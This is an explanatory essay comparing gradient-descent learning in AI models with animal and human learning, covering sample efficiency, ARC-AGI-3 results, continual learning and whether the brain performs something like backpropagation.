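In a 2021 study, Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues let mice wander freely for one night in a dark labyrinth that branched six times and had 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. Thirsty mice learned to run to the water without a wrong turn after about ten drinks. The researchers estimated that this was roughly a thousand times faster than mice learn in a standard laboratory task, where they repeatedly choose between two options. Many of the mice improved suddenly, from one minute to the next.

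The thousandfold difference is between two tasks learned by the same species with the same synapses, so the learning rule can't be the whole explanation for why mice learn mazes so quickly. A maze resembles a burrow, and an animal that evolved in burrows presumably has suitable priors. Drives also matter, since even mice that weren't thirsty explored the labyrinth.

The mouse had also experienced much more than ten drinks. Mice made about 2,000 turns an hour, nearly all of them without reward, and each turn was a chance to learn the layout. Counting only rewards makes animals look more efficient than they are. Counting only part of a machine's experience has the same effect, which may be why Dreamer 4 looks so good when we count only its time in the real game.

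### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) directly compares people and AI on new games. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence. The test consists of 135 small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, but kept objects, simple geometry, basic physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. Tsividis's team wrote much the same assumptions into their program.

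Scores depend on how many actions a player takes. If the human reference for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

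To set the human reference, the foundation tested 458 members of the public, who saw each game once. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But individual players often failed, finishing 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The reference for a level is the median performance of the players who completed it, so an AI that scores 100% has done better than most people would.

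The best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared. The adapter in the table below keeps a model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard set-up keeps only what the model writes down.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
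| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On this test, at least, the gap in how much experience a new task requires closed in about six months.

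Better planning seems to be a large part of the reason. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking what was where. Two months earlier, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described software that made older models do something similar. The software had the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99% without changing the weights. In both cases, a network trained by gradient descent built a world model in its working notes from only a handful of observations.

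Memory mattered almost as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the model could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The skill also doesn't require a giant commercial model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6% on a competition leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics card. Frieder's agent recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and never trained on the test games.

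Byrnes's objection applies again to the thinking, which isn't counted. GPT-6 Astra used few moves but a lot of computation. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas a human tester received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved.

Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that an earlier model, Gemini 3, had absorbed material from the foundation's previous tests. Its reasoning used the colour numbering from those tests, which nobody had told it. The foundation limits such preparation by keeping most of the new games private and making them unlike the public ones, but this can't rule out training on thousands of home-made imitations. Many of the human testers presumably had relevant practice too, from years of playing video games.

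Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning who has argued for symbolic world models, was pleased to see GPT-6 Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called their robustness the key unknown and expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games are well suited to planning because nothing moves until the player does and the rules never change partway through. Neither condition holds for a mouse in a labyrinth or a learner driver.

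### What kind of gap is left

If the missing pieces are priors, drives and planning, and gradient descent can train or use all of them, then the gap comes from the training recipe rather than the learning rule. More text alone might never supply these pieces, so a plain next-word predictor might still differ in kind from an animal. But developers have kept changing the recipe, and on ARC-AGI-3 those changes raised models' scores from almost zero to the human level without replacing gradient descent.

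The games don't measure how the models acquired their priors. Before its first puzzle, a model has trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, while a person has at most 750 megabytes of information from evolution and perhaps twenty years of experience. Both can then learn a new game in a few dozen moves, but the person needed far less text to reach that point.

Evolution could explain the difference if a starting point small enough to fit in a genome would let gradient descent reach adult competence on a childhood's worth of experience. The chick and child-video experiments make that plausible for basic vision, but nobody has found such a starting point for reasoning or language.

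## Can a trained model go on learning as an animal does?

Someone who has worked out an unfamiliar game can usually still play it a week later, but a released language model starts each conversation from the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which developers may collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, so users never talk to the model while it is learning. Animals have no such cycle, which makes this a promising candidate for a difference in kind.

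### Context and weights

In-context learning works through stored activations. For each input token, every layer of the network computes and stores a set of numbers, which the same layer uses when it processes later tokens. A rule on the first page can therefore affect an answer on the fiftieth without any change to the weights.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a trained model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. They describe a transformer as adapting at only two speeds. Its attention layers adapt to every token, while the layers that store most of its knowledge don't change after training.

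Animals have several memory systems too. A new memory first stabilises at the synapses, soon after the event. Later the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, replays recent activity, which helps the cortex take over the memory. But the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that these systems overlap in time. Synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for particular events works over periods both shorter than a minute and much longer, so there is no point at which an animal's experience stops being "context" and becomes "training".

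### Is training more like evolution?

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman also compares gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to the learning an animal does during its life. He adds that, under certain assumptions, natural selection on average changes a trait in the direction that most increases fitness, much as gradient descent changes a weight in the direction that most reduces error.

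Training differs from evolution, and a model's context from a lifetime of learning, in ways that weaken the analogy. Buckman concedes that a genome is much smaller than a trained model, and that a model starts a session far more capable than a newborn. Training would have to stand for school as well as evolution, since it teaches models things that no genome contains, such as tax law. The context is also too small to hold a lifetime of experience, since the 200 million words that a person encounters by adulthood would fill a million-token window more than 200 times.

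In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) instead compare weight learning to change at synapses, and in-context learning to working memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind. Psychologists have often proposed that people have two learning systems, because the order of examples can have opposite effects. People learn two categories better by seeing one at a time if a simple rule separates them, but better from a random mixture if there is no simple rule.

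Russin and colleagues gave transformers a category-learning task. Each of 64 items had two features, similar to the length and angle of a line. The category depended on one feature in one version of the task and on both in the other. The network studied 32 items and then classified the rest. In both versions, a network that could learn only by changing its weights did better when examples of the two categories were mixed than when they were grouped, because studying one category overwrote what it had learned about the other.

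The team then trained a network on many small categorisation tasks until it could learn new ones in context. With both modes active, this network showed the human pattern. When it could infer the rule from the context, it made few errors, so gradient descent hardly changed the weights. When it couldn't, its errors led to larger changes.

This also explains why people who learn something quickly while holding it all in mind tend to remember it less well later. When the team randomly blocked the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly but remembered more once those examples were no longer in its context.

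The preference for one category at a time came from the practice tasks, which the team had arranged that way. However, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed a similar preference on a related task without that practice. A gradient-trained network can apparently reproduce both patterns of human learning, but it needs both modes of learning, and a released language model has only one.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

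In 2026 Byrnes argued that in-context learning can't replace weight learning, however long the context becomes. He was thinking of changes like the one that turns a 15-year-old into a world expert of 35. No system of notes could substitute for those twenty years, he says, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, and record its moves as it improves from random play over a million steps. Each step changes its weights a little, and later changes build on earlier ones.
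2. Train a transformer to predict the program's next move from this record, just as a language model predicts the next token.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. To keep improving as the program would, it has to work out how the program would play after millions of further updates.
4. The transformer can use only its activations for this, and it has a fixed number of layers.
5. It will therefore imitate the standard of play it has seen, but won't go on to discover much better strategies as the program would.

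A predictor with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program, find the one that was learning, and run it, but a transformer is limited to what its layers can compute. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out.

He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates through in-context learning, and cites a 2022 result that showed this. One reader added that the number of updates it can imitate can't exceed some multiple of its number of layers, however long the context is. The reader thought this made the problem one of transformer design, since the limit would apply whatever the weights were.

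Several research teams have reported that transformers learned how to learn by training on records of other programs' learning. Byrnes doesn't believe the reports, because he hasn't seen a case where the transformer discovered strategies better than any in its training data. Someone who wins a video game in two tries after watching a friend beat it has learned that game but hasn't learned how to learn games. He suggests ending the records well before the original program has finished improving, then checking whether the transformer improves further. Another reader offered a counterexample, but conceded after some discussion that its main graph didn't show the transformer improving beyond its training data.

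Byrnes expects someone to invent a machine that learns continually, and he thinks its code may well contain gradient steps, so his argument is not an objection to gradient descent. If he is right, a frozen transformer differs in kind from an animal because it has no way to change its weights during use. He is more pessimistic about language models. He doubts that a closed group of them could invent useful new concepts and train those concepts into their own weights, though he gives less argument for this and says that time will tell.

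### The linear algebra textbooks

To illustrate the limit, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers) and nothing that depends on it. An experimenter puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

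Concepts that build on each other are difficult for a trained model to learn. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 40 to make sense of each new concept. It would understand matrices by layer 40 and matrix multiplication by layer 80, but the remaining 20 layers would be too few for eigenvectors.

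Stored activations don't solve this, because a layer can look up only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A result that took 40 layers to compute is available from layer 41 upwards, but never lower down. A student, by contrast, understands the word "matrix" at a glance after a few weeks of study, because her synapses have changed.

One reader replied that the model could get around the limit by writing. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would give a 100-layer model up to a million sequential layers of computation. The model could write a clear explanation of matrices, and the stored activations for that explanation would act much like updated weights. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when the first doesn't help.

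Byrnes answers that the model's own explanation is just more textbook material. The textbooks presumably explain matrices clearly already, and the network still has to make sense of any explanation "with fresh eyes" each time it produces a token. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass through its layers. Even if the student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, she would need weeks to understand them.

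The answer depends largely on how much of a new idea a model can preserve in words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. Words can clearly preserve some ideas, such as the game rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down for itself on ARC-AGI-3. But it could build those rules from familiar concepts such as objects and movement, and Byrnes doesn't count new combinations of known ideas as learning.

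The reader who proposed writing as a solution concedes that current models would fail the linear algebra test and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach them to pass it. Other readers considered feeding the last layer's output for the previous token into the first layer, so that not everything would have to be put into words. Nobody has run the experiment, though models trained only on old texts would come close to what it requires.

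Byrnes also offers indirect evidence that models get new concepts mainly from training. He points to developers' heavy spending on training data, and says that models are most likely to fail on large private codebases that resemble nothing online. He also wrote that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics, but they have since begun to produce new mathematical results steadily. This weakens his case without refuting it, because a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

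### What happens when the weights do change

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The traditional objection is catastrophic interference, in which learning a new task ruins performance on old ones. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, which gradient descent reaches by setting both weights to 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 3. Training on B alone raises *w*₁ to 3, which changes the network's answer to A from 2 to 4. If the trainer alternates the tasks, the weights settle at 3 and −1, which solves both.

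Interleaving old and new material prevents new learning from overwriting old learning. According to one influential theory, this is the purpose of the hippocampus, which stores an event quickly and then lets the cortex learn it slowly, mixed with other experiences. Engineers copied the idea as replay, in which a network practises on stored examples while it learns new ones. Storing everything becomes impractical as tasks accumulate, so researchers also developed methods to protect the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

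Earlier training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Sutton's remedy for such problems is continual backprop, but there are others. Lampinen notes that two standard techniques, weight decay and layer normalisation (which keeps activations within a steady range), already reduce the loss of plasticity substantially. Some researchers think the problem arises largely because experimenters switch abruptly from one task to the next.

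Lampinen argues that large pretrained models have made both problems much smaller. Developers train a language model in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. In larger networks, learning one task interferes less with others, partly because different tasks change different weights. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with network size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the earlier layers often retain the relevant knowledge, and retraining the output layer can recover it.

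If this is right, interference was largely a difference of degree, and scale has done much to reduce it. Interference is still expensive in some industries. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance, as 25 product configurations came into use over five years. Methods designed to prevent forgetting lowered measures of cost by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training.

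The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) also says that updating a language model during use usually causes catastrophic forgetting or allows only very small changes. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lampinen, because a developer's training stage uses a huge amount of varied material, while a day's work in one office provides a tiny, narrow dataset.

Lampinen thinks the weak point of language models is now cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than she has, but they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest. Lampinen adds that this may not matter for every purpose, because a model can have new insights in a field it learned inefficiently.

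### Eight sentences about chess

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, directly compared weight learning in models with learning in people. They made up rankings of how well five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, played chess. The learners saw eight statements comparing neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and had to say whether each was true or false. The test covered all 40 possible comparisons, including reversed ones and ones that required several steps of reasoning.

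The researchers tested 72 people, who each went through the statements 20 times. They gave three open models of about 70 billion parameters the same statements 75 times, using gradient descent to adjust a small set of added weights. They also tested the models with the statements in context and the weights unchanged.

| | People | Models, weight learning | Models, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% on the eight statements | 10 | 35 | 2 |
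| Test score when Einstein ranked above Presley | 90% | 79% | Between the two |
| Test score when Presley ranked above Einstein | 86% | 73% | Between the two |

The difference in speed was only 3.5-fold, far smaller than the ratios for language or driving. The difference in what the learners could do afterwards is more telling. The models answered all eight training statements perfectly but did no better than guessing on reversed statements. More repetition would probably not have helped, because the models had almost no error left to correct.

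The people had done more than memorise. Of the 54 whose answers the researchers analysed, 29 said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, though nobody had told them to. People who used the ranking in the test scored about 10 points higher than those who didn't, and answered faster. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking into the context of one of the models, it too answered almost perfectly, so it could use the ranking even though it hadn't constructed one itself.

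The comparison favours people in one respect, because the researchers excluded the 18 who failed to learn the statements well enough. The models are also old by current standards. The weight training only rewarded them for answering "true" or "false" and gave them no opportunity to think about the statements between repetitions. A person who sees that Lincoln beats Presley and Presley beats Kennedy can work out that Lincoln beats Kennedy and remember it. A developer could have a model do the same and then train it on its conclusions, so the experiment is better evidence against this way of using gradient descent than against gradient descent itself.

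### Moving experience into the weights

Training a model on its own inferences is one of the methods on Lampinen's list. Another is context distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has a document in its context and the student doesn't. Software generates questions about the document, the teacher answers them, and gradient descent changes the student's weights to minimise

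KL(*p*(answer | question, document) ‖ *p*′(answer | question)),

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each answer, and KL measures how far apart they are. When this distance reaches zero, the student answers as if it had the document in front of it.

This is slow because every document requires its own round of training. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the result of that training. The network takes a document and directly produces a small set of changes to the model's weights. For each weight matrix *W* it alters, it produces two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, and the new matrix is *W* + α*BA*, where α is a scaling factor. If *W* had 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adjustment would need about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

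On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model that had absorbed a passage this way reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. The update took less than a second. On 100 passages from the same test, ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and did worse.

The network that generates the updates was trained by gradient descent, but it doesn't use gradient descent when it processes a document. In effect, gradient descent produced another learning rule, one that needs only a single reading. So even if the brain's learning rule turns out to be quite different from gradient descent, gradient descent might still produce something like it.

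*Internalizer* (2026) extended this approach to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters. After absorbing an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of its tokens, about 22 percentage points more than before. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but the test measures recall of the text, and Han and McClelland's models could also recall what they had learned.

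Distillation is also limited because the student model learns to imitate a teacher that has only read the document. If Byrnes is right that a model couldn't understand linear algebra from its context, the teacher would have no understanding to pass on. One of his readers suggested a repeated cycle in which the model learns a little in context, trains it into the weights, and then reads more with the improved weights. A person taking a course does something similar over a term. Byrnes doesn't rule out such a loop in general, but he says the learning would then come from the code that runs it, which is compatible with his argument about frozen weights.

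Behrouz and colleagues try to remove the boundary between context and weights. Their design, called Hope, has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow ones keep knowledge for longer. When a fast block forgets something, the model can partly recover it from a slower one. The updates are still a form of gradient descent, but they continue while the model is in use.

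In one test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. An ordinary model could learn either language in context, but after studying one and then the other, it did little better than before studying either. A version with three extra levels of memory also studied them in sequence, and it nearly matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned each language separately. More levels helped, as we would expect if ordinary models fail because they lack a range of learning speeds. But the experiments used small models, and learning two languages in a row is much less demanding than learning throughout a working life.

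### What released systems do

In February, S&P Global (2026) singled out a method called TTT-E2E because it updates a model's weights while the model is in use, which most released systems still can't do.

Developers mostly rely on notes instead. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an assistant can save short memories that go into every later session and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, a model with a million-token window keeps half free for the current task and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, so the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a new model that can inherit the notes and condense them. On this view, each release acts as the slow update to long-term memory, and people need to change their synapses so often only because their working memory is so small.

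This could work well for facts about a company, such as which language it prefers or where it keeps its files, but it is less convincing for skills that are hard to put into words. The essay accepts that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next release, and that current models are not yet very good at writing or using notes.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the prediction looks reasonable only if keeping notes counts as continual learning. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through changes to a model's weights may be closer than most people assume.

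At least one commercial system already updates its weights as people use it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on real users' interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison reported by Daily Dose of Data Science, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the system learns from many users at once, so a programmer who spends an afternoon explaining an unusual codebase contributes only a little to the next version and may have to explain it again the next day.

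## Does the brain learn by something like gradient descent?

An animal's synapses change throughout its life, and learning depends on changing the right ones. When a tennis player hits a ball into the net, a huge number of synapses take part in the stroke, but only some contribute to the mistake. Working out which connections caused a success or an error is called credit assignment. Backpropagation does this in artificial networks, but nobody knows how brains do it.

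If brains use something close to backpropagation, their learning rule can't explain why they need less data than AI systems, so the explanation has to lie in priors, drives, memory or the experience itself. If brains use a different rule, it could be better or worse than backpropagation.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Francis Crick published a sceptical article about backpropagation in the brain in 1989, and many scientists still share his doubts. One doubt is about how the error would travel back. In the earlier chain of two connections, the correction to the first weight depended on the second weight, which a chip can look up. But a synapse carries signals in one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return along a different fibre. The strength of that fibre would have to keep matching the strength of the forward synapse as it changed.

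Timing is another difficulty. A training program runs the network forward, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs the calculation backwards. A brain keeps seeing and moving while it learns, so it has no obvious time for a backward pass or place to store the activity.

The updates also need coordination. In an artificial network, every correction comes from the same error at the output, and the program changes all the weights together before it shows the next example. A synapse has direct access only to the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it.

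### Rules that get around the objections

Feedback alignment removes the need for matching connections by sending the error back through fixed random ones. In the same chain, the true slope for the first weight was −2 × 3 × 2 = −12, where 3 is the second weight. A random feedback connection with a strength of 1 would give −2 × 1 × 2 = −4, which is too small but has the right sign. In a large network, about half of the random connections have the wrong sign at first. Learning can still work because the forward weights gradually change until the random feedback points in roughly the right direction.

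In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and some cells represent the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. The cells adjust their activity until these differences are as small as possible. Each connection then changes in proportion to the difference at one end multiplied by the activity at the other, so it needs only local information. Under certain conditions, these changes are close to those backpropagation would compute.

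Equilibrium propagation uses one network for both jobs. The network settles into a stable state in response to an input. Something then nudges its output slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes in proportion to

(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ after the nudge − *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ before it)/β,

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the activities of the two cells it joins and β is the strength of the nudge. As the nudge gets weaker, this approaches the true slope. No separate circuit carries the error, but the network still needs two phases, and its connections have to be equally strong in both directions.

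Recent models are also designed to work without the phases. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a network that learns continuously while it processes its input. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* reports a theory of how cortical networks could learn patterns that unfold over time, such as speech, from the signals available at each synapse at each moment.

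Some form of backpropagation is therefore possible in living tissue, but the biologically plausible substitutes can work poorly. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the independent researcher Leutenegger (2026) used different learning rules to train copies of one small vision network on the same 8,000 photographs. The networks then sorted new photographs into ten categories.

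| Learning rule | Correct on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% |
| No training | 10.0% |

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one. Backpropagation trained the final layers of both the network that used this rule and the predictive coding network, which helped them. Each figure comes from a single trained network, and other versions of these rules might do better. Still, all the trained networks saw the same pictures, and the one trained entirely by backpropagation learned the most from them. If the brain uses one of the other rules, that rule is unlikely to explain the brain's advantage.

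### Any rule that works goes downhill

There is a general argument that the brain must be doing something like gradient descent, whatever its cells do in detail. Suppose that all the weights change by small amounts, Δ*w*. The new error is then approximately

*L* + Δ*w* · ∇*L*,

where *L* is the old error and ∇*L* is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The dot means multiplying each change by its slope and adding up the results. The error falls only if this sum is negative. Any rule that reliably reduces an error in small steps must therefore move the weights downhill on average, even if nothing in the brain ever computes a slope.

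The argument is correct but proves little. Natural selection also goes downhill in this sense, as Buckman's comparison with evolution implies, but it is extremely slow. A learning rule's updates could point 89 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent and still satisfy the inequality.

The slowest learning rules use trial and error. A brain could vary all its synapses at random, check whether performance improved, and keep or reverse the change. In a network with *n* weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√*n* of its length along the steepest direction. Matching the precision that backpropagation gets from one example would take roughly *n* trials. A brain with 150 trillion synapses would not have time for that many, since a twenty-year-old has been alive for only 630 million seconds.

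García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, argue that biological learning is closer to trial and error than to backpropagation, with natural noise in the brain supplying the trials. They point out that modern trial-and-error methods can compete with backpropagation in some artificial networks. The brain would also need fewer trials if it varied the activity of whole neurons rather than individual synapses, or if only a few neurons mattered for a given task. But they accept that such methods generally need more samples than backpropagation, so if they are right about the brain, people learn from little data despite having a less efficient learning rule.

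The inequality also doesn't specify which error the brain is reducing. The brain may be reducing many cost functions at once, as Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed, and none of these functions has to resemble next-token prediction. The approximation holds only for small changes, but some changes in the brain are large and sudden.

### Mice that steer with ten neurons

The main practical question is whether each neuron gets its own correction. Dopamine and similar chemicals reach large groups of neurons at once, so on their own they can signal that things went well but not which cells were responsible. Backpropagation gives each unit its own signal. Experimenters have had trouble looking for such signals in the brain because they don't normally know what a particular neuron contributes to a task, so they can't tell what its correction should be.

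In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this problem by choosing how each neuron would affect the task. The figures here come from that preprint; *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In each of six mice, the team picked 8 or 10 neurons in the cortex and divided them at random into two groups. A microscope measured the neurons' activity, and software converted it into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

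The team set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed about half the time by chance. Late in the two weeks of training, the mice succeeded on 80% of trials. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way.

The researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and further out along its main dendrite, the branch through which signals from other brain areas are thought to arrive. They then checked whether the signal in the dendrite was larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body. While the mouse was getting closer to the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively quiet. While it was getting further away, this reversed. All six mice showed the effect. If the brain broadcast a single error signal, both groups of neurons should have shown the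 same pattern.

The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. One of the main analyses used 466 "neurons", but the six mice had at most ten control neurons each, or 60 in total, so it must have included the same cells again on different days. The agreement between all six animals is therefore more convincing than the very small *p*-values.

To test whether the signals mattered, the team trained other mice while using light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the outer dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and these mice succeeded on only 56% of late trials, which was not reliably above chance. MIT, where the team works, describes this as a failure to learn when the instructive signals were inhibited. However, in a separate measurement, the same light also cut the neurons' overall activity by almost 80%. The team recalibrated the task to allow for this, but such a large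 drop in activity also gives the mouse much less to learn from, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the teaching signal from the effect of losing activity.

The results from Francioni and colleagues are the best evidence so far that a brain gives individual neurons their own corrections. They are weaker evidence for backpropagation, because the dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, while backpropagation uses the error itself. The researchers note that the results would also fit target propagation, which gives each cell a desired level of activity instead of an error. They also can't yet tell whether the signals change synapses or only influence what the neurons do next.

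More importantly, the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so they acted as the output layer of a network, where credit assignment is easy. The experiment wasn't designed to test the hard part, which is tracing the error back through several layers of cells that affect the result only indirectly.

### A theory of backpropagation in the cortex

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes how the neocortex, the folded outer part of the mammalian brain, could do the hard part. As in equilibrium propagation, the error is the difference between two states of one network. The paper also proposes a source for the two states.

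According to O'Reilly, the brain repeats a cycle about five times a second:

1. Many areas of the cortex send weak signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Together these signals form a prediction of what the senses will report next.
2. About 100 milliseconds later, a few very strong connections from lower areas of the cortex fire in a burst and impose the actual outcome on the same thalamic cells.
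3. The thalamus sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Two-way connections spread the change from one pattern to the next through the layers.
4. Each synapse strengthens if activity rose between the prediction and the outcome, and weakens if activity fell.

Both states are ordinary activity, so no cell has to represent the error and the feedback doesn't interrupt perception. A synapse could detect the rise or fall by comparing a fast running average of its activity with a slow one. When activity rises, the fast average exceeds the slow one. O'Reilly suggests that two competing enzymes make this comparison, one responding more quickly than the other.

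In 2026, Jang, O'Reilly and two colleagues used a laboratory preparation to test the theory's unusual prediction about synapses. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time and repeated each pattern ten times.

| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Change in the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pulses a second | 50 | Stronger |
| 50 | 25 | Weaker |
| 25 | 25 | None |
| 50 | 50 | None |

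Traditional theories hold that cells that are active together strengthen their connection. The steady 50 involved the most activity, so these theories predict it should have had the largest effect, but it had none. The rising and falling patterns contained the same amount of activity as each other, in a different order, and had opposite effects. This supports the theory being tested, because few other accounts would predict all four outcomes. However, the evidence comes from one experiment outside a living animal, by a team that includes the theory's author. The experiment also tested the rule only at a single synapse, not whether the cortex carries errors across many layers.

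O'Reilly also argues that backpropagation is the only serious candidate for the brain, since no other algorithm has trained networks to anything like human-level ability. This argument is less persuasive because it rests on what engineers have found on digital chips over several decades, and evolution had different materials and far more time. It also leaves out the main reason to suspect that the brain uses something else, which is that brains learn from far less data than networks do.

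The theory doesn't fit easily with the mouse experiment either. Francioni and colleagues favour models in which error signals arrive in a separate part of the neuron, while O'Reilly doubts that the cortex keeps such signals apart. Both could be right if different neurons learn in different ways. The mice were using cells from layer 5, which carries much of the cortex's output, and O'Reilly thinks those cells have an additional, faster way of learning.

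### Looking for the backward pass in brain scans

If the human brain runs something like backpropagation when it sees a picture, brain scans might show it. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for it by showing the same pictures to people and to eight vision networks. One set of scans showed where brain activity occurred in eight people, and another showed when it occurred in four people. For each picture, the team recorded each network layer's activity as it processed the image and the gradients that backpropagation would send back through that layer. They then tested how well the activity and the gradients each predicted the brain's response.

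As in earlier studies, forward activity in early layers best predicted the first visual areas and the earliest responses, and forward activity in deeper layers predicted higher areas and later responses. The gradients predicted brain activity too, including some that the forward activity couldn't account for, mostly in higher visual areas between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared.

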